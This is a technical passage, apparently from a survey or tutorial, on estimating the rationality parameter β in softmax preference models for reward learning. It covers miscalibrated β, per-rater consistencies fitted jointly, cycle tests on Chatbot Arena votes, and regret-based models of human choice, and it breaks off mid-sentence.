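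The proposition about people who never err is false for the softmax model. Its proof drops the denominator of the softmax formula. Suppose a person whose true weights are w = (0.45, 0.89) correctly picks a unit of feature 2 over a unit of feature 1. With β̂ = 1, this answer has a probability of 61% under the true weights but 80% under w = (−0.71, 0.71). The most probable weights therefore have the wrong sign on feature 1, although the person made no mistake. The proposition holds only at β̂ = 0, where all candidates are equally likely, and in the limit of infinite β̂, where every candidate that agrees with all the answers has a likelihood of 1. This matters for the advice because the proposition was the argument that a low β̂ does no harm when people are reliable.

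Underestimating β causes several problems. In the stopping example, the learner collects 26 answers instead of 6. Underestimation also distorts the direction of the estimated weights when their length is fixed and the questions are unevenly spread. For the three questions above, with unlimited data, a β̂ that is 2.46 times too low causes an error of 9 degrees, while one that is 2.46 times too high causes an error of 7 degrees, so erring low isn't any safer in this example.

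When Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared error in the weights instead of the lost reward, the default did worse than the fitted value for consistent people too. They attribute this to constant shifts in the reward, which may leave behavior unchanged. The length of the estimate could also be responsible. A learner with a low β̂ stays uncertain, so it averages over many different vectors of length 1. The result is a short vector, which can point the right way and still have a large squared error.

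A wrong β̂ also harms learning when the learner chooses what to ask. In one simulation, the person's true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stop signals and 0.1 for demonstrations, and the default β̂ was 1 for all three. Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses of β̂ separately, correcting it only for choosing questions or only for interpreting the answers. Correcting it for choosing questions made a large difference, because a learner that underestimates how reliable comparisons are doesn't ask for enough of them. In another simulation, where demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the default of 10 overestimated β for every kind, the value used to interpret the answers mattered more.

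Underestimating β is also risky when a later decision depends on the size of the reward. Dividing θ by a β̂ that is four times too low makes every reward look four times too large. In the earlier example of the scenic route, a learner who assumed β̂ = 1 for a person whose β was 4 would take the detour, even though the battery power it uses is worth twice as much as the view.

The advice is sound for a learner that has few answers, treats every mistake as serious and only needs to rank the options, but it is a poor rule when the learner chooses its own questions or weighs the learned reward against a separate penalty.

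### Measuring β instead of guessing it

If the length of the weights is free, it is better to leave it free and let the answers determine θ. Choices alone can't separate β from w, so separating them takes outside information. Calibration on known rewards supplies that information, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it requires giving the person a reward function to follow. Their participants compared paths by points displayed on a screen. Someone who adds up points accurately may still answer inconsistently when judging which of two drives feels more comfortable.

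Payments offer another way to find β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers a planner who pays households to reduce their heating or cooling when the electricity grid is short of power. The planner learns θ from pairwise choices, but needs the cost of the discomfort in dollars. To find β, the planner offers a household two arrangements that differ only in payment. The discomfort cancels, so the household picks the higher payment with log-odds of β times the difference in payment. If it picks the arrangement that pays a dollar more 88% of the time, β is 2 per dollar, and a discomfort with a scaled weight of 1 costs the household 50 cents.

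Hardly anyone turns down an extra dollar for the same thing. If no respondent did, the estimate of β would be infinite, and every discomfort would seem to be worth zero dollars. People also probably waver over discomfort for reasons that don't arise when they compare two sums of money. According to the paper, any pair of arrangements would work in principle. Pairs that differ in both comfort and payment seem much more promising, and with them payment becomes one more feature, whose scaled weight is β. The paper's main analysis assumes that β is known and equal to 1, so its results don't test this procedure.

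A Bayesian learner can also give β a prior and infer it together with the weights. Shen and colleagues tested how much their method depends on this prior, using simulated people who gave 10, 25 or 100 answers. When they halved the spread of the prior on the logarithm of the noise level, the nominal 90% intervals for w still contained the true values 88% to 90% of the time, but coverage for θ fell to between 79% and 89%. A wrong prior on the weights lowered coverage for w more. When the learner expected the weights to be more equal than they were, its intervals for w contained the true values only 71% to 77% of the time. These results suggest that being vague about β is fairly safe, but they provide little evidence about how well the method learns β, because the intervals for w were still 92% to 100% as wide as before the first answer.

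### A different β for each comparison

So far β̂ has been the same for every comparison, so a learner with free weights could compensate for a wrong value by rescaling the weights. Rescaling can't compensate if β̂ varies between comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β̂ to reduce the influence of answers that reflect a cognitive bias, such as fixating on the first number a person hears.

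A language model acts as a judge. It looks at the prompt, both responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The comparison then gets its own consistency,

β̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D))),

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β̂ drops around it. In the larger of two experiments k was 30 and c was 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β̂ of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The reward model trains on the usual likelihood with these values. Starting from a tie, each answer pulls on the reward gap in proportion to its β̂.

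Horter and colleagues built their training data from two datasets of questions designed to trigger biases. The larger has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, and the smaller has 205 questions covering eight. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a biased one, and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these choices, and a language model on the learned reward.

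| Language model (larger dataset) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β̂ = 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a varying β̂ | 67.6% |

Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, as expected if a uniform β̂ only rescales the reward. Random values did no better. When the simulated people preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the varying β̂ still led to 53.5% correct answers. On the smaller dataset, it beat the fixed values by a wide margin, but its lead of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not significant with only 21 test questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

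The method can favor the correct answer even when biased choices outnumber correct ones three to one. It does so whenever the consistency of the correct choices, β₁, is more than three times that of the biased ones, β₂. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition. The judge's opinion therefore decides the outcome, and the simulated people's choices count mainly when the judge approves of them.

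The results by type of bias fit this account. For all 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with β̂ = 1. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. β̂ also had to depend on the choice, not just the question. When Horter and colleagues set β̂ only by how likely a question was to trigger a bias, the result was no better than with a fixed β̂, because this reduced the weight of correct and biased answers to the same question equally.

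The method also relied on information that might not be available elsewhere. The researchers chose k and c by how well the reward model picked out correct answers on a validation set. On the larger dataset, they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. Both steps require questions with known correct answers. In addition, none of the preferences came from real people. Matters of taste have no correct answers to check the judge against, so a low β̂ might simply discount people whose preferences are odd by the judge's standards. Horter and colleagues recognize this risk of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that it intervenes only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

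## Combining choosers who differ in consistency

Most large preference datasets come from many people, some of whom answer more carefully than others. Suppose for now that they all share the same reward weights w and differ only in consistency. Fitting a single β to everyone's answers can then give the wrong weights, even with unlimited data.

### How pooling distorts the weights

Take two people, one with β = 2 and one with β = 0.2, who answer every question equally often.

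| Reward gap | Better option chosen, β = 2 | Better option chosen, β = 0.2 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 1.53 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

Pooling does more than change the scale, because the pooled log-odds are not proportional to the reward gap. Tripling the gap from 1 to 3 multiplies them by only 1.7. For small gaps, they grow by 1.1 per unit of reward, the average of the two consistencies. For large gaps, they grow by only 0.2 per unit, because nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the noisy person.

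Suppose the learner uses two questions. The first is a choice between one unit of feature 1 and nothing, with a gap of 1. The second is a choice between one unit of feature 2 and nothing, with a gap of 3. The true weight on feature 2 is three times the weight on feature 1, but the pooled fit makes it only 1.7 times as large, and the direction of the weights is off by about 13 degrees.

The distortion can be much worse if different people answer different questions. If the consistent person answers only the first question and the noisy person only the second, the log-odds are 2 and 0.6. Feature 1 then seems to count more than three times as much as feature 2, when it really counts a third as much.

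Pooling doesn't distort the direction of the learned weights if everyone answers the same mix of Gaussian questions with equal variance in every direction. This follows from the same symmetry that keeps a wrong β from distorting the direction for one person.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, study this problem for language models that judge other models' answers. They simulated 500 datasets per setting, with judges of differing consistency, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the rewards. The intervals from a pooled fit contained the true values less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell further as comparisons accumulated because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Fitting a separate β for each judge kept coverage near 95% and also produced shorter intervals.

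### One β for each person

If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can fit all the consistencies along with the weights. Write β_k for the consistency of person k. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(w, β₁, …, β_m) = Σ log σ(y β_k w·x),

where the sum runs over all answers and k is the person who gave each one.

The *ratios* of the β's are identifiable. If each person's questions span the whole space, their choices determine their scaled weights θ_k = β_k w, as shown earlier. These vectors all point in the direction of w, so the lengths of any two people's vectors have the ratio β_k/β_j. The overall scale of the β's is a convention, because multiplying w by c and dividing every β by c leaves every θ_k unchanged. Xu and colleagues set it by making the β's multiply to 1.

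Once one person's answers have determined the direction of w, a single repeated question is enough to place anyone else's β relative to theirs. The options in that question must differ in reward, since everyone chooses at random between equally good options, whatever their β. There must also be some overlap in the features people are asked about. In the example where each person answered about a different feature, the choices determine only β₁w₁ and β₂w₂, so no method could recover β₁/β₂ or w₁/w₂.

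In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use the fact that the ratios are identifiable to learn rewards and consistencies jointly. This requires no calibration on known rewards, unlike measuring one person's β. They also analyze how assuming equal consistency affects the accuracy of the learned rewards. They tested the method by having agents base their behavior on the learned rewards, and report that it performed better. All of this assumes that the people have the same rewards.

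The joint likelihood automatically gives some people's answers more weight. Each answer contributes

β_k σ(−y β_k w·x) y x

to the gradient with respect to w. At a reward gap of 1, a mistake by the person with β = 2 pulls on the weights 16 times as hard as a mistake by the person with β = 0.2. A correct answer pulls only 2.6 times as hard, because a correct answer from a consistent person is no surprise. Someone with β = 0 has no influence, and someone with a negative β, who tends to choose the worse option, counts in reverse.

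Allowing negative values of β brings back the ambiguity between a sincere person and a contrarian, now for the whole group at once, so the learner has to assume something about who is answering sincerely. Xu and colleagues avoid this by requiring every β to be positive.

### Fitting rewards and consistencies together

The joint log-likelihood is not concave, unlike the one for a single θ. Doubling w and halving every β at a maximum gives another maximum, as does halving w and doubling every β. Averaging these two new solutions multiplies every log-odds by 1.56, which makes the answers less probable. Shah and Zhou (2014) wrote in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* that they knew of no method with a convex objective for inferring answers and workers' abilities together.

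However, the problem is concave in either the rewards or the β's when the other is held fixed. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore take gradient steps on both, computing each step with the other held at its current value. They prove that this method converges quickly to near the true values if it starts close enough to them.

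Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the same model by *expectation-maximization*, a method that alternates between averaging over unobserved quantities and maximizing the result. Each item has its own reward r. Write η for the log-odds of a recorded answer, which is β_k times the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The method attaches to each answer an imaginary random number ω with a *Pólya-Gamma* distribution, for which

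σ(η) = ½ ∫ exp(η/2 − ωη²/2) p(ω) dω.

For any given ω, the logarithm of the integrand is quadratic in η, which makes it easy to maximize. The procedure is:

1. Compute η for every answer from the current rewards and consistencies.
2. Replace ω by its average, κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), or 1/4 when η = 0.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and set each person's consistency to β_k = Σd/(2Σκd²), where d is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one.
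4. Hold the β's fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, in which each answer has weight β_k²κ. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until they settle.
5. Shift and rescale the rewards to have mean 0 and mean square 1, adjust the β's to match, and return to step 1.

Suppose a person answers ten questions, each with a reward gap of 1, and picks the better option eight times. Then Σd = 8 − 2 = 6. With κ = 1/4, step 3 gives β = 1.2. If the rewards stay fixed, repeating steps 1 to 3 gives 1.34 and then 1.37, converging to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% choice. Someone who picks the worse option eight times gets −1.39, and someone who splits five to five gets 0. Shejole and colleagues also add a prior that pulls every β toward zero, so a person with few answers starts with little influence.

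Each round of expectation-maximization raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the method can still stop short of the global maximum. Shejole and colleagues prove that every local solution of the maximization step is close to the best one, but only under conditions that are far from typical. The theorem assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and β values of at most 1, so nobody picks the better option more than 55% of the time. It also requires the number of comparisons to grow like the number of people times the number of items. For the larger of their two real datasets, this product is about 37 million, 150 times the number of comparisons collected. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

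In the first dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, across 9,150 photographs. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, across 472 passages. The correct order was taken from actual ages and standard reading levels. The baselines included the ordinary pooled softmax fit, Jin and colleagues' gradient method, and CrowdBT, which assumes that each worker's softmax choice is flipped with some fixed probability.

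| Method | Pairs ordered correctly, ages | Pairs ordered correctly, passages | Running time, ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled softmax | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On the photographs, modeling each worker's consistency added only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. The expectation-maximization method uses the same model as Jin and colleagues' method and is almost as accurate, so its main advantage is speed.

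The benefit was clearer when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workers. Some spammers chose at random, some favored one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. On the photographs, their method and the one from Jin and colleagues stayed the most accurate as spammers were added, while the pooled fit got much worse.

They also simulated workers whose β's were spread evenly from −1 to 1. The pooled fit did badly regardless of the number of comparisons, because a worker with β and one with −β cancel exactly, leaving every pooled frequency at 50%. It is also impossible to tell from the choices alone which half of these workers is answering in reverse, so any method needs outside information to distinguish the correct ranking from its reverse.

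When the β's were between 0 and 1 and data were scarce, the pooled fit beat the joint methods. The smallest of these datasets had 2,000 comparisons from 500 workers, and four answers per worker are too few to measure anyone's consistency. Pooling is biased but requires estimating far fewer numbers, so it can be the better choice when each person answers only a few questions and nobody answers in reverse.

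### Whom to ask

A learner that knows the β's can also choose who answers each question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less consistent person is often more informative than the most consistent one, because their mistakes show how large the reward gap between the options is. If a perfectly consistent person prefers A to B, the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much.

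Fisher information shows when this happens. With β known, one answer gives information β²p(1−p) about the size of the reward gap:

| True reward gap | Information from β = 2 | Information from β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.0092 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 0.0079 |

At a reward gap of 1, the consistent person's answers are 42 times as informative as the noisy person's. At a gap of 5, the noisy person's answers are 43 times as informative, because the consistent person errs only once in 22,000 answers. Answers are most informative at log-odds of about 2.4, so the ideal β for a gap of 5 is about 0.5.

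Barnett and colleagues' algorithm calculates how accurate the learner's belief would be, on average, after each available person's answer. It then asks the person whose answer would make the belief most accurate on average. They measure accuracy by squared error or by the probability density at the true weights. They avoid volume removal because a larger β removes more volume whether or not the resulting belief is more accurate.

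The algorithm was tested on simulated restaurant choices with three features: cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant caters to vegans. The 21 simulated people had β's evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In each of 100 runs, the learner asked 100 random questions. Choosing the person actively gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most consistent person, asking someone at random, or always asking the person with β = 1. The algorithm asked consistent people at first, to find out which options were better, and less consistent people later, to find out by how much.

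The finding holds only if the learner is already fairly sure which option is better. If its belief about the gap is very broad or centered on zero, a more consistent person is more informative. The size of the gap must also matter, which it does here because the weights can have any length within a wide range.

The questions were also random, which strongly favored noisy people. With weights drawn from −10 to 10 and two features ranging from 1 to 10, the typical reward gap was about 30, so even someone with β = 0.2 typically faced log-odds of 6. A learner that can choose its questions could instead ask a consistent person about near-ties. A tie gives information about the direction of w in proportion to β², so the most consistent person is always the best to ask.

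Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every chooser's β. Calibrating on known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their experiments, could supply these values. When the length of the weight vector is not fixed, the ratios between the β values from a joint fit would also be enough, though estimating them uses some of the answers that the algorithm is meant to save.

### When people want different things

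Everything so far assumes that people share the same w. If they don't, disagreement can look like noise. Suppose three quarters of a group always choose the faster of two drives and the rest always choose the smoother one. If each person answers once, the data look the same as if everyone chose the faster drive with probability 3/4, or log-odds of ln 3. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes a population in which every annotator's choices are deterministic but their personal biases follow Gumbel distributions. The choice of a randomly selected annotator then follows the softmax rule exactly.

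Giving each person their own β doesn't distinguish people who choose inconsistently from people whose weights differ. Suppose the questions are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the other people's answers have already determined w. Someone who never errs, but whose own weights point 60 degrees away from w, picks the option that is better under w 67% of the time. The fit gives this person a β of about 1. At 90 degrees they get a β of 0, the same as someone who answers at random, and beyond 90 degrees their β is negative.

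Fitting one shared reward along with a β for each person can count a minority's choices as evidence against their own preference if β can be negative. Suppose 80 people prefer spicy food and 20 prefer mild food, and each chooses their favorite 90% of the time. In the pooled data, 74% of choices are for spicy food, which gives log-odds of about 1.0. A joint fit that allows negative β's models the 20 as people who answer in reverse. Their choices of mild food then count as evidence *for* spicy food, and the fitted reward favors spicy food for everyone, with log-odds of 2.2 for the majority. Jin and colleagues call people with a negative β adversarial, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether someone is an adversary or has the opposite taste.

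Xu and colleagues warn that a judge's β measures how strongly the judge follows the ranking learned from all the judges, not whether the judge is correct. Barnett and colleagues leave the case of people with different tastes to future work.

With enough answers from each person, the learner can check for this by fitting a separate θ_k to each person and testing whether the directions differ by more than their standard errors allow. It can also look for *cycles*, in which someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Noise sometimes produces cycles, but a person who always follows their own rewards never will, however unusual their tastes.

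*Who can we trust?* (2026) reports this kind of evidence for language models that judge texts. Judges with a low β in the joint fit tended to produce more cycles, so at least part of their low β reflected real inconsistency. The fitted β's also correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings matched human judgments on a set of text summaries, although the fit used no human labels. The first check will flag someone whose choices favor the opposite of what the majority wants, because their θ_k points the other way. But neither check can show whether that person has the opposite taste or is answering in reverse.

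## When people's errors do not follow the softmax rule

The methods so far assume that some θ, or one θ for each person, gives the right probability for every choice. If no such θ exists, a learner can still fit the softmax model, and the estimate still converges with enough answers, but the value it converges to depends on which questions the learner asked.

### What the fit converges to

Suppose that, in the long run, people pick the first option in some question with probability q, while the model predicts p. The average log-likelihood of an answer is then q log p + (1−q) log(1−p). This is largest at p = q, and any other p falls short of the maximum by

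D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)),

which is called the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Maximizing the likelihood therefore minimizes the average of D over the questions, with each question counted as often as the learner asked it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for comparisons from any source, even if the people who made them have no reward function at all. If a softmax model matches all the choice probabilities, the fit finds it. Otherwise it finds the softmax model closest to the real choices on the questions asked.

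Take the earlier example of a person who presses the wrong key one time in ten, however easy the question. They like both features, and they like feature 2 more. They therefore choose feature 1 over nothing, feature 2 over nothing, and feature 2 over feature 1 90% of the time each. With unlimited answers, the fit depends on how often the learner asks the third question:

| Frequency of the third question, relative to each of the others | Fitted θ | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 |
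|---|---|---|
| Never asked | (2.20, 2.20) | 1.0 |
| A tenth as often | (1.94, 2.52) | 1.3 |
| Equally often | (1.63, 3.27) | 2.0 |
| Ten times as often | (1.55, 3.67) | 2.4 |

The person would give the same answers to these questions whether their true ratio was 1.1 or 50, so the fitted ratio comes entirely from the design.

Pukdee and colleagues simulated this kind of convergence. They altered a set of softmax choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, but kept the closest softmax model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards learned from either set of choices were close to that model's. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original choices and 6.6 for the altered ones. Checking only whether the reward estimates had stabilized would not have revealed the problem.

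Pukdee and colleagues also describe a kind of dataset that a softmax model always fits. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, the matching reward is the logarithm of how many times as often the first source produces an answer as the second does. Developers sometimes build data this way, with one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. If they produce the good answer by editing the bad one, independence fails, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign. But independence can also fail when people follow the softmax rule exactly, for example if they compare only A with B and C with D.

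### Close calls and hidden differences

People may also choose less reliably on some questions because the relevant difference is hard to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the first option are

η + β_q w·x,

where β_q measures how much attention the person gives to the difference in question q, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring the longer answer. This extends the earlier derivation of the softmax rule from the cost of gathering information, by letting some questions cost more to evaluate than others. The derivation applies once the facts about both options are fixed, and Xing adopts the formula for choice data in general as a simplifying assumption.

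Suppose a person compares two accurate summaries of a report, and one is slightly better written, so the reward gap is 0.2. β_q is 1. In another pair, one summary contains a serious false claim that is hard to spot, so the gap is 4 but β_q is only 0.05. In both cases the log-odds are 0.2, and the person picks the better summary 55% of the time. A softmax model fit with a single β therefore assigns both pairs the same small reward gap.

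If a person completely overlooks the difference between two options, an even split in their choices contains no information about the reward gap. This is a particular problem for a learner that looks for near-ties.

### A test for whether any reward function fits

Constant attention with no default tendency only rescales the reward. When attention varies, there may be no reward function that reproduces the choices. Xing gives an exact condition for a set of options linked by comparisons: the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle. For three options,

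log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

If each option has a scaled reward, the log-odds of each pairwise choice are the difference between two rewards, so they sum to zero around any cycle. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can set one option's reward to zero and define each other option's reward as the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to that option. Two paths can't give different totals, because following one out and the other back would make a cycle with a nonzero sum.

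For three options, the condition is the transitivity of odds described earlier, so the person in the running example passes the test. For the person who slips one time in ten, the log-odds of feature 2 over feature 1, feature 1 over nothing, and nothing over feature 2 sum to ln 9 + ln 9 − ln 9 = ln 9 instead of 0, so they fail even though their majority choices are consistent. The test is much stricter than checking whether someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the log-odds must also be linear in x.

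A default tendency can also pass the test even when it doesn't match what the person would want on reflection. If a familiar format adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds in every comparison, the answer's fitted reward will include that amount.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three options with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the cases Xing mentions, with the fit worked out for unlimited answers and equally frequent questions:

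| Comparison | True reward gap | β_q | First option chosen | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Most people choose the better option in every pair, but the fitted rewards rank B first, at 1.11, ahead of A at 0.98 and C at 0. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2 rather than 0, so no reward function fits exactly.

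The reversal follows from the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is zero when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit therefore ranks options by their total wins. With 100 answers to each question, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. B wins more because its advantage over C is obvious, while both of A's advantages are hard to see.

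The fitted ranking also depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. If it asked people to choose between A and B twice as often as between any other pair, the fit would rank A first, even though everyone would answer each question as before.

### Why more answers don't help

In this example, a learner could get the correct ranking by looking at the majority in each pair, because the model has no default tendencies and attention is never negative. The sizes of the gaps remain unknown. Any rewards in the same order fit the choices perfectly if the attention to each pair is

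β_q = log-odds / reward gap.

Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 work as well as 2, 1 and 0. If default tendencies can also differ between pairs, the order is lost as well. Choose any rewards and any levels of attention, and set

η = log-odds − β_q × reward gap

for each pair. The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. More answers determine the log-odds more precisely, but they can't show how to divide the log-odds into reward, attention and default. A prior or a larger neural network can pick one of the possible explanations, but the choices provide no evidence for that pick.

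Xing's result depends on the model being extremely flexible. A learner that could assume, for example, that attention depends only on an answer's length would have far fewer explanations to choose from. The proof still shows that such an assumption must come from something other than the choices.

Low attention also makes answers less informative when the learner knows β_q and there is no default. To tell whether a reward gap is +δ or −δ with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least

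1.62 / (β_q δ tanh(β_q δ/2))

answers. For the hidden false claim this is about 81. If a fact-checking tool raised β_q to 1, the person would choose the better summary 98% of the time, and a single answer would be enough. Xing concludes that helping people notice differences can be worth more than collecting more labels.

Measurements other than choices, such as response times, could help too. Xing analyzed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The task's designers set the true gap, so Xing could estimate each person's β directly. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while a response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. But all these gaps were visible, so the data don't show that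 response times can reveal a hidden difference. Someone who never notices a false claim might take as long to choose as someone facing a real tie.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, the data had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The test statistic was the *cyclic share*, the part of the squared log-odds that no set of rewards can represent.

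Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated votes from the best softmax fit 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of runs. The cyclic share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008).

This is decent evidence that giving each model a single reward can't explain the votes, but the misfit is tiny. After correcting for chance, it is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, whereas a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

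The link to attention is much less certain. The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected by chance), smaller for creative prompts and absent for mathematics. None of these subsets had enough data for a strong test, and checking mathematical answers presumably takes as much attention as checking code. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts can create cycles by itself. Combining votes could also hide large differences in attention between individual answers, so the small misfit doesn't rule them out.

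### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

The softmax rule can also fail because the person is judging something other than the assumed reward. Robots often learn from people's choices between short clips of behavior, on the assumption that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare *regret*, or how far the behavior falls short of the best possible.

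Write V(s) for the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation s onward. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)].

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts 10 steps from its goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the second has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With β = 1, the softmax rule applied to regret predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

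When actions have unpredictable results, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, end with the task finished, and involve no chance. The choice between them may therefore not matter for full-length trajectories from a shared start.

The argument for regret as a basis for learning is that it makes the best behavior identifiable:

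1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. If people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips show which ones have the least.
3. Those clips contain every optimal action in every situation, which is all an agent needs to behave optimally.

The proof doesn't require softmax errors, or any errors at all. It also doesn't require identifying w, since many reward functions lead to the same best behavior.

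Even when people compare clips by total reward, their choices may not identify the best behavior. Suppose a gamble pays either r or −10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays 0. For any positive r, people who never err prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, but the gamble is worth taking only if r is above 10. Softmax errors would solve this problem because their frequency depends on the size of the difference in reward. But they don't help if the clips are equally long and the task can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step then changes no choice, but it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best policy is to keep the task going by never reaching the goal. If each clip is one step long, choices also can't show how much the person discounts later rewards.

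These results describe what the learner could infer if people judged by regret. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards shown as dollars, and asked them to compare three-step clips. They analyzed 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Model of the person | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
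|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on V(start), reward and V(end) | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than total reward did, and the flexible model did better still. Its weights on a clip's starting point, total reward and end point had the ratio −0.53 to 1 to 0.94. Regret implies −1 to 1 to 1, and total reward implies 0 to 1 to 0. People clearly cared about where a clip ended, but they gave its starting point only about half the weight that regret implies.

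The regret model's advantage in learning was smaller. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal deliveries. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the total-reward model. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, it had performed worse than random behavior.

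Their data also provide a rare test for constant slips. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer to each model did not improve its predictions. But the researchers had removed 35 people who at least once preferred a clip of the van hitting a sheep, and 58 others who failed a comprehension test. Removing them would have eliminated many of the obvious slips that the extra term was meant to capture.

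Knox and colleagues raise several objections themselves. People can judge regret only if they recognize good play, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. In games of chance, they may well prefer a lucky outcome to a wise decision. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V depends on the reward function still being learned. Knox and colleagues approximated it from a library of precomputed policies, which may be hard to build for complex tasks.

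### When small errors in the model cause large errors in the reward

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one alarming and one reassuring result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study demonstrations, where the learner infers the reward from a person's actions, and measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between real and assumed action probabilities.

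The worst-case result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model error, a person could stay within that limit and still have true reward parameters so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half its largest possible value. In the proof, this person strongly favors actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals are so narrow that they barely affect the model error, but they contain all the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

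The reassuring result assumes that the log-likelihood curves downward by at least some amount c in every direction, for both the real and the assumed person. Then

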